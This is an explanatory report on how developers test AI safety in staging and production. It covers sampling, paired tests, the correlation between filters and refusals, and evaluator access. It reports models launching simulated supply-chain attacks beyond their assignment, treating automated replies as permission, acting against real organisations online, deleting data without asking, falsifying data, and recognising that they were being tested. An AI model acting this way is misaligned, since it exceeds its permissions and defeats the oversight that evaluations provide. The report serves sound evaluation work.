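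The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 13 bad replies, compared with 24 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 357,000 replies to match the weighted estimate's precision. Weighting could reduce the required sample even more for rarer behaviours, which is why Williams and colleagues propose it for failures too rare for their replay to detect.

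The method becomes unreliable if the developer grades too few of the unsuspicious conversations. If the developer graded 1 in 1,000 of them instead of 1 in 10, the sample would miss all 20 of the remaining bad replies about 98% of the time, and the estimate would be 80. In the other 2% of cases, a single bad reply would count as 1,000 and push the estimate above 1,000. The weights also magnify the grader's mistakes. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the grader would wrongly flag about 95 unsuspicious replies in the original example, and each would count as 10. A person therefore has to check the flags before the developer uses them.

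### Conversations that nobody can grade

A fixed test set contains only the developer's own prompts, so it raises few privacy problems. Grading production conversations means processing what users wrote, which may include medical details, company secrets or other people's names. Rao and colleagues describe a conflict between privacy and detail. A tool that reports only totals protects users, but an engineer often needs the conversation itself to find the cause of a fault. Even a log without names can identify someone if it contains precise times and a record of what an agent did.

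Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't sent in as feedback. Under such rules, an automated grader could detect twice the usual rate of bad replies from one pool while the engineers who have to fix the problem can't read any of those replies. They could write test prompts that imitate the problem and run them on the same pool, although a fault that depends on a long private session may be hard to reproduce.

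Some traffic is missing from the sample, such as the enterprise and API conversations that OpenAI's deployment study left out. Suppose the missing traffic makes up 40% of all replies, and the failure rate in the rest is 10 per 100,000. The overall rate is then 10 if the missing traffic has the same failure rate, but 18 if its rate is 30. Grading more of the available conversations gives a more precise estimate of their failure rate but no information about the rate in the missing traffic.

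A developer can send test prompts to some of the servers that handle this hidden traffic, through the enterprise service or the API, without reading any customer's messages. A business customer can also run its own test set on the product it has bought. These tests would reveal a serving fault, but not how often those customers' own requests lead to bad replies. If the customer's contract allows it, an automatic filter can also count how often it flags text without showing that text to staff.

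### Harm that happens before detection

Monitoring detects a fault only after it has reached users. Suppose an update doubles the rate of a bad behaviour from 10 to 20 per 100,000 replies. Even if the developer grades every reply, it needs 235,000 of them to detect the change, and about 47 of those will be bad, half because of the update. If it grades 1 in 100, users will have received about 23.5 million replies, including about 4,700 bad ones, by the time the sample is large enough.

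Grading a larger share of the traffic shortens the wait for a detection, though the number of grades needed stays the same. If the developer grades 1 in 10 replies instead of 1 in 100, about 470 bad replies reach users before detection instead of 4,700. But grading then costs ten times as much every day, including days when nothing is wrong, which is hard to justify for minor failures. For severe failures, even the lowest achievable number may be unacceptable. A filter that can stop a reply midway is then more useful than a count of how many bad replies reached users.

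Fixed prompts can shorten the delay without using any more of users' conversations. A developer with 20 pools could test each one every hour, but 480 comparisons a day at the 5% level would produce about 24 false alarms. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would reduce that to about one every three weeks, but each hourly test would then need about 6,700 replies to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. At one cent per reply, grading the replies from all 480 tests would cost about $32,000 a day for one behaviour, plus the cost of generating them. Hourly tests on a few hundred prompts would be much cheaper and would still catch large faults, such as a filter that has stopped running.

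The developer also has to decide in advance which result will trigger action. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said that monitoring needs a baseline and a threshold for corrective action or review. They also said it is often unclear what to do when an anomaly appears. Without a rule set in advance, staff may detect a problem and still leave the faulty version running while they discuss it.

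### Anthropic's promise

After the Claude faults of 2025, Anthropic promised to run its quality evaluations "continuously on true production systems", which it said would catch problems such as the routing fault. It had also developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions of the serving stack from broken ones, and had added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Anthropic didn't mention safety evaluations in the promise. It also didn't set a schedule or commit to publishing the results, so outsiders would find it hard to check whether the promise is kept.

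The Claude Code faults of 2026 don't show whether Anthropic kept the promise, because continuous tests of the model's servers could have run every hour without detecting the faults. The month-long filter trial shows that Anthropic can measure a safeguard on live traffic, but it counted refusals and did not test the quality of answers.

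## Choosing the environment that counts as representative

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before monitoring can show what happens to users, so it has to choose a test environment. The right choice depends on the claim the test is meant to support. "This model can't break into a company network" is a claim about the worst the model could do. "An ordinary customer can't get it to write an attack" is a claim about the whole product, and "it oversteps its permissions in fewer than one coding task in a thousand" is a claim about frequency. A test that supports one of these claims may be almost irrelevant to the others.

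### What the model could do at worst

To find the worst case, evaluators switch off the filters and try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They give the model good tools, a large budget and many attempts. Sometimes they use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer every request.

The argument for testing this way is that protections outside the weights can fail. A misplaced flag switched off Anthropic's bioweapons filters on its contractor platforms for 11 months. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a model fails at a dangerous task even with every advantage, the developer doesn't need a filter to stop the model from doing that task.

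UK AISI's hardest test of this kind is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The model starts without a login and has to take control of the research department's Windows systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

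A success proves that the model has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because better elicitation might have produced a success. UK AISI has found that raising an agent's compute limit changes its measured capability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute regards even the Zero Energy results as a minimum. So Sol's failures don't show that it couldn't solve the test with a higher compute limit or a human guiding it.

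Removing refusals doesn't always produce the highest score either. OpenAI tested Astra and a helpful-only model on predicting how mutations change a human protein, a stand-in for dangerous biological design. Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only model 0.35. On a test about coronaviruses entering cells, Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only model 0.45. These differences may be due to chance, but an evaluator can test both versions and use the higher score, as OpenAI did for the protein test.

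If only the ordinary version of a model is available, refusals can hide its ability. On questions about fixing laboratory experiments, Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. If OpenAI adjusted the score by leaving out refused questions, Astra refused about 24% of all the questions. The adjusted score would then reflect its ability on the full set only if it would have done equally well on the questions it refused, which may have been the hardest.

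The main objection to testing without safeguards is that people may take the result as a forecast of real attacks. Such a forecast depends on the target as well as the model, and Zero Energy was an unusual target. Help Net Security reports that Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond, and that one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A routing mistake also let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into. But the network had no real users to trick and none of the neglected old systems that attackers often exploit, so it is hard to say whether a typical company would be easier or harder to attack.

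These tests can also be dangerous. UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions UK AISI counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other 2. UK AISI ran the later Zero Energy evaluations without internet access.

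### Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks

Evaluators also switch off safeguards to study what a model tends to do. Before Astra's release, UK AISI tested whether it would carry out a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which other language models simulated every tool and website. In these exercises, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident.

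According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The cyber classifiers meant to block this activity were off. The result is good evidence that Astra will sometimes attack systems outside its assignment when nothing stops it, and that it did so more often than its predecessors under the same conditions.

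The 29.2%, like the 55.4% in OpenAI's decoy test, is not an estimate of the rate for customers, because they rarely set such tasks and their requests pass through the classifiers. Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. UK AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions.

Even within the simulation, the rate depended heavily on the setup. When UK AISI rewrote the task to rule out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell from 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) to 2 of 500 (0.4%). The 12.0% comes from OpenAI's system card for Astra and is lower than the figure given earlier for the same evaluation. The two figures may come from different sets of runs or different definitions of an attack.

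The simulated user also affected Astra's behaviour. Astra often asked for permission before acting and received an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A real user might have said no. To find out what the released product would do, an evaluator therefore has to restore the classifiers and include a realistic user who can answer questions.

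### What users can obtain

For a claim about what users can get from a product, the full released system is the natural environment to test. Testing the model and its filters separately would miss the effects of other parts, such as a system prompt that makes the model more cautious or a fallback model that answers a blocked request.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 makes an unusually explicit distinction between a model and a product. The two have identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Anthropic used Mythos for tests of underlying ability and Fable for tests meant to match what the public gets.

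A high score for Mythos on a hacking test shows what the weights can do, and so what an attacker might gain by getting past Fable's filters, but a Fable user may not be able to get the same help. If Fable refuses the same tasks, its protections worked on those requests, though the weights could still be harmful.

The name "Mythos 5.1" is slightly ambiguous, though. Anthropic introduces it as a configuration with more permissive safeguards, but describes it in the test methods as having none. Which safeguards are relaxed also depends on the customer's programme. Life sciences and cybersecurity have separate programmes, and the cybersecurity one had not yet started when Anthropic published the card. A test with every filter off would therefore overstate how much help with hacking a vetted biologist can get from the model.

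Anthropic's results also show that the product around a model can change a safety finding. Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's responses. A business that uses the same model through the API with its own prompt may not get that improvement.

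The strongest objection to testing "the full released system" is that a model is often released in more than one configuration. OpenAI offers vetted security workers a setting called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks on a client's own systems, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. A claim about what "users" can obtain from Astra is therefore incomplete without their level of access.

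OpenAI's protections also differ between interfaces. Its new monitor for misaligned actions doesn't cover Astra in the older Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. In the newer Responses API, the monitor checks some requests but can't link them into one conversation or pause that conversation automatically. An evaluator who sees the monitor stop an agent in ChatGPT can't assume it would stop the same agent through the API.

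A good result may also mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough. Four private companies attacked Astra's safeguards before release, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. To help them search more effectively, OpenAI showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, information that ordinary users don't get. This made the test less realistic, but it was justified because a determined attacker may have months to learn what the testers had to find out in a short engagement.

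### How often it happens

Measuring how common a behaviour is requires traffic in its natural proportions, which neither a worst-case test nor an attack on the filters provides. OpenAI approximated such traffic for Astra by using simulated tools to replay 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees.

A monitor then rated Astra's next turn in each task for misalignment on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 means serious actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and level 4 means actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, or 0.063% of tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. There were no level 4 flags, but with this sample size, that only rules out rates above about 1 in 18,000 tasks at 95% confidence.

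The 0.063% and UK AISI's 29.2% are compatible because they cover different behaviours, and employees rarely give a coding agent the kind of task that provokes a supply-chain attack.

Traffic represents only the people it was sampled from. OpenAI's employees may write clearer instructions than its customers do, and they have little reason to seek help with a crime. The replay also wasn't completely convincing, since Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, though that traffic came from several models. Excluding the tasks where either model showed such awareness hardly changed the comparison between Astra and Sol, but that check would miss cases where a model recognized the test without showing it in its reasoning.

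### When refusals and filters fail together

For many kinds of misuse, harm requires two failures: the model has to comply, and the safeguards have to miss it. Developers often measure these separately, and multiplying the two rates seems an obvious way to get the chance of both. But the correct formula is

P(harmful reply reaches the user) = P(model complies) × P(safeguards miss it, given that the model complied)

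The last term can be much larger than the filter's overall miss rate, because the requests that fool the model may also fool the filter. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 harmful requests, of which 9,000 are plain and 1,000 are cleverly disguised. In this invented example, the model and the filter fail independently within each group:

| Requests | Model complies | Filter misses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
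| 9,000 plain | 90 (1%) | 180 (2%) | 2 |
| 1,000 disguised | 400 (40%) | 500 (50%) | 200 |
| All 10,000 | 490 (4.9%) | 680 (6.8%) | 202 (2.0%) |

The model complies with 4.9% of all requests, and the filter misses 6.8% of them. There are 202 harmful replies, about six times the 33 (0.33%) that multiplying these rates would give, because the filter misses 41% of the requests the model complies with. An attacker who knows the disguise and uses it every time would succeed in 20% of attempts.

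From the two overall rates alone, an evaluator could conclude only that the number of harmful replies is between 0 and 490. Multiplying the rates can also give too high a figure. If the developer trained the filter on exactly the requests that the model handles badly, the filter may work best on those requests.

OpenAI tries to reduce this problem by training Astra's refusals about biology separately from its classifiers, in order "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training should help, but some attacks can defeat both layers for the same reason. If a user splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking steps across several accounts, neither the model nor a filter that reads one conversation has much evidence of danger. Filters that read the model's internal activations may also miss the same requests as the model, because a request that the model doesn't recognize as dangerous may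 leave little trace there.

A better method is for the evaluator to collect the conversations in which the model complied with the filters off, then run them through the filters. In the example, the evaluator would send 490 conversations and find that the filter missed about 202. This works well for a single reply, but an agent that is blocked halfway through a task may try something else, and a fallback model may give its own harmful answer. The evaluator has to run the complete stack for those systems.

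### The same prompts on two stacks

Once the claim is clear, the developer can check whether its staging environment is close enough to production to support it. The developer starts by listing every difference in chips, numerical precision, cache settings, sampling, system prompt, tools, router and filters. Some differences are deliberate, such as the lack of filters, which a worst-case test should leave out. The developer then has to measure the combined effect of the rest.

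To compare staging with production, the developer sends the same prompts to both stacks and has the same grader label the replies without knowing which stack produced them. The prompts should include long conversations, since short ones may never trigger cache eviction. Borderline prompts will reveal differences fastest, but to estimate an overall rate, the developer needs a sample of the requests that the claim covers.

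Before looking at the results, the developer should decide how large a difference it can tolerate. If the product receives a million dangerous requests a year, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in compliance means 1,000 more harmful replies. That might be acceptable if the replies are mild insults, but not if they are weapons instructions. A developer who sets the limit afterwards will be tempted to choose one the model has already met.

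Suppose the developer sends 10,000 harmful prompts to both stacks, with these results:

| | Production refuses | Production complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Staging refuses** | 9,944 | 12 |
| **Staging complies** | 4 | 40 |

Compliance is 0.44% in staging and 0.52% in production, a net rise of 0.08 percentage points. The 9,984 prompts with the same outcome on both stacks say nothing about the direction of a change, so the standard test, McNemar's exact test, uses only the 16 flips. If the stacks were equally likely to comply, each flip would be like a coin toss. The chance of 16 tosses splitting 12 to 4 or more unevenly, in either direction, is

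p = 2 × (1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 2¹⁶ ≈ 0.077

The numbers in brackets count the ways to get 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 heads. A high p-value can simply mean that the test was too small, so a developer who reports "no significant difference" because 0.077 is above the usual threshold of 0.05 has not shown that the stacks are equivalent. If the developer had sent only 1,000 prompts and seen two flips to compliance and none to refusal, the measured rise would be larger, but p would be 0.5 because the evidence would be far weaker.

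An equivalence test instead checks whether the data rule out a difference as large as the tolerance. The standard error of the net change is approximately the square root of the number of flips, divided by the number of prompts, here √16 / 10,000, or 0.04 percentage points. The highest rise compatible with the data, at one-sided 95% confidence, is 0.08 + 1.645 × 0.04 ≈ 0.15 points. This result shows that the stacks are equivalent if the developer had set a tolerance of 0.2 points, despite the imbalance in the flips, but not if it had set one of 0.1 points.

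The number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, if the stacks really have the same rate, is approximately

n = 8.6 × f / d²

Here *f* is the share of prompts that flip and *d* is the tolerance, both as fractions. If 0.16% of prompts flip, as in this example and in Kadadekar's corrected estimate for small models, a tolerance of 0.1 points requires about 14,000 prompts. Halving the tolerance quadruples that to about 55,000.

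Random sampling means the test needs many more prompts. In the earlier example of a 3% compliance rate, where about 5.8% of prompts flip by chance, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points requires about 500,000 prompts. The number will usually be smaller, because models refuse many prompts nearly every time. Running both stacks at temperature 0 removes most of this noise, but it can't show how often users will be affected.

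If the difference is too large, the developer can restore production settings in staging one at a time until the gap closes. The developer may also have to test combinations of settings, since some faults appear only when two settings are combined, as Anthropic's top-k fault did.

### Server pools and retests

One comparison isn't enough for a service with several pools of servers. Suppose production has three pools, and compliance is higher than in staging by the following amounts:

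| Pool | Share of traffic | Rise in compliance, in points |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.02 |
| B | 9.2% | 0.05 |
| C | 0.8% | 3.00 |

The traffic-weighted average is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.092 × 0.05 + 0.008 × 3 ≈ 0.05 points, which is within a tolerance of 0.1. But pool C's 3 points is 30 times the tolerance, and sticky routing will send some users there repeatedly. The developer should therefore report both the average, which is relevant to total harm, and the result for the worst pool, which shows what an unlucky user or an attacker who has found that pool will get.

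When a developer tests many pools, the worst result is partly due to chance. Even if 20 pools are identical, one will come last, and its measured rate will probably be higher than its true rate. The developer can correct for this by retesting that pool with new prompts and reporting the second result.

A comparison is valid only until the stack changes, so the developer should also name in advance the changes that require a new one. The faults and experiments in earlier sections suggest rules such as these:

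| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New snapshot, or weights stored at lower precision | All safety tests, including those with safeguards off |
| New chips, kernels or cache settings | The paired test on every affected pool, with long conversations |
| New system prompt, tools or harness | Tests of the full product, including agent tasks |
| New router or load-balancing rule | A check of which servers answer, and the paired test on pools that gain traffic |
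| New filter threshold or fallback model | Harmful and harmless requests through the complete stack |
| Existing model in a new product | Tests of the full product, and a new sample of traffic |

The last row describes a common situation. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September it had added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that use Astra. Even with the same weights, an agent that runs all day has different tools, memories and opportunities from a chatbot, so replayed chat conversations would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

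Full retests after every small edit would be too slow for companies that change their software daily. A developer can instead run a few hundred fixed prompts after each change and save the full comparison for the changes in the table or for a suspicious result. The full comparison also needs to run on a regular schedule, because tests triggered only by reported changes won't catch unauthorized ones.

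### What official guidance asks for

Under NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023), organisations should show how a system performs in conditions similar to those where they will deploy it, and document the limits on applying those results elsewhere. The framework doesn't define how similar the conditions have to be, so a developer could follow it in good faith by testing with the same prompts and tools as in production but different chips and cache settings.

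The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is more specific. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, calls for eliciting a model's abilities strongly enough to match what realistic attackers could achieve. It also calls for elicitation that matches the expected context of use, such as the tools the model will have. The first requirement corresponds to the claim about the worst case, and the second to the claim about the product. With some exceptions, the code also provides for outside evaluators to have access to the most capable released version and to the one with the fewest safety measures.

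Neither document sets a numerical tolerance for differences between staging and production. A regulator could require developers to state their tolerance and publish the result of a paired test, without prescribing particular hardware.

Chan suggests that a regulator could also use prediction tests, by designing new evaluations and asking the developer to predict the results. If the developer did little better than chance, the regulator could demand more testing or closer monitoring before release. A regulator could adapt this test by asking the developer to predict production results from staging results.

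Chan acknowledges that running more tests might be easier, and that penalizing underestimates of danger more heavily could push developers to exaggerate it. An exaggerated prediction about the serving gap would at least be easy to expose, because the regulator could compare it with measurements after release.

### What outside evaluators can see

Few outside evaluators can run the whole procedure, because they rarely have access to both the staging and production stacks. For the 5.1 models, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and gave external evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Evaluators can use these versions to study the model, but not to find out what Anthropic's production servers add.

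OpenAI gave different groups different kinds of access to Astra. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received an ordinary pre-release version, a helpful-only version and two configurations with safeguards, so it could measure both Astra's dangerous abilities and the protections around them. In its test of the safeguards, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it was meant to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%.

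Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a near-final version of Astra for three days and could read its reasoning for two of them. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time.

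A model can also change between an outside test and its release. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that, after the Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter cyber safeguards. This is a fair reason to doubt that the public can run the same attack, but it doesn't weaken UK AISI's claim about what the model can do without those safeguards. Outsiders can't judge how much the stricter safeguards help without testing them.

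Security concerns may make access harder to arrange. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra, and would recommend security controls to partners running risky evaluations. Recommending controls is reasonable after that summer's incidents, but each added control, such as a blocked network, can make the test environment less like production.

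After release, any evaluator can buy access to the production system and rerun prompts from earlier tests. But sending thousands of harmful requests from one account may change how the system treats that account. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers high-risk, and it may restrict or ban them. The refusal rate could therefore rise during the test, and later results would no longer represent what an ordinary user gets. To avoid this, the evaluator needs an agreement that exempts its accounts from these penalties and leaves every other protection in place.

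In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could send the same prompts to staging and production and see which pool of servers answered, but only if they have access to the production servers and the records of recent changes. If they can use only a research cluster, they will be no better able to make this comparison than other outside testers.
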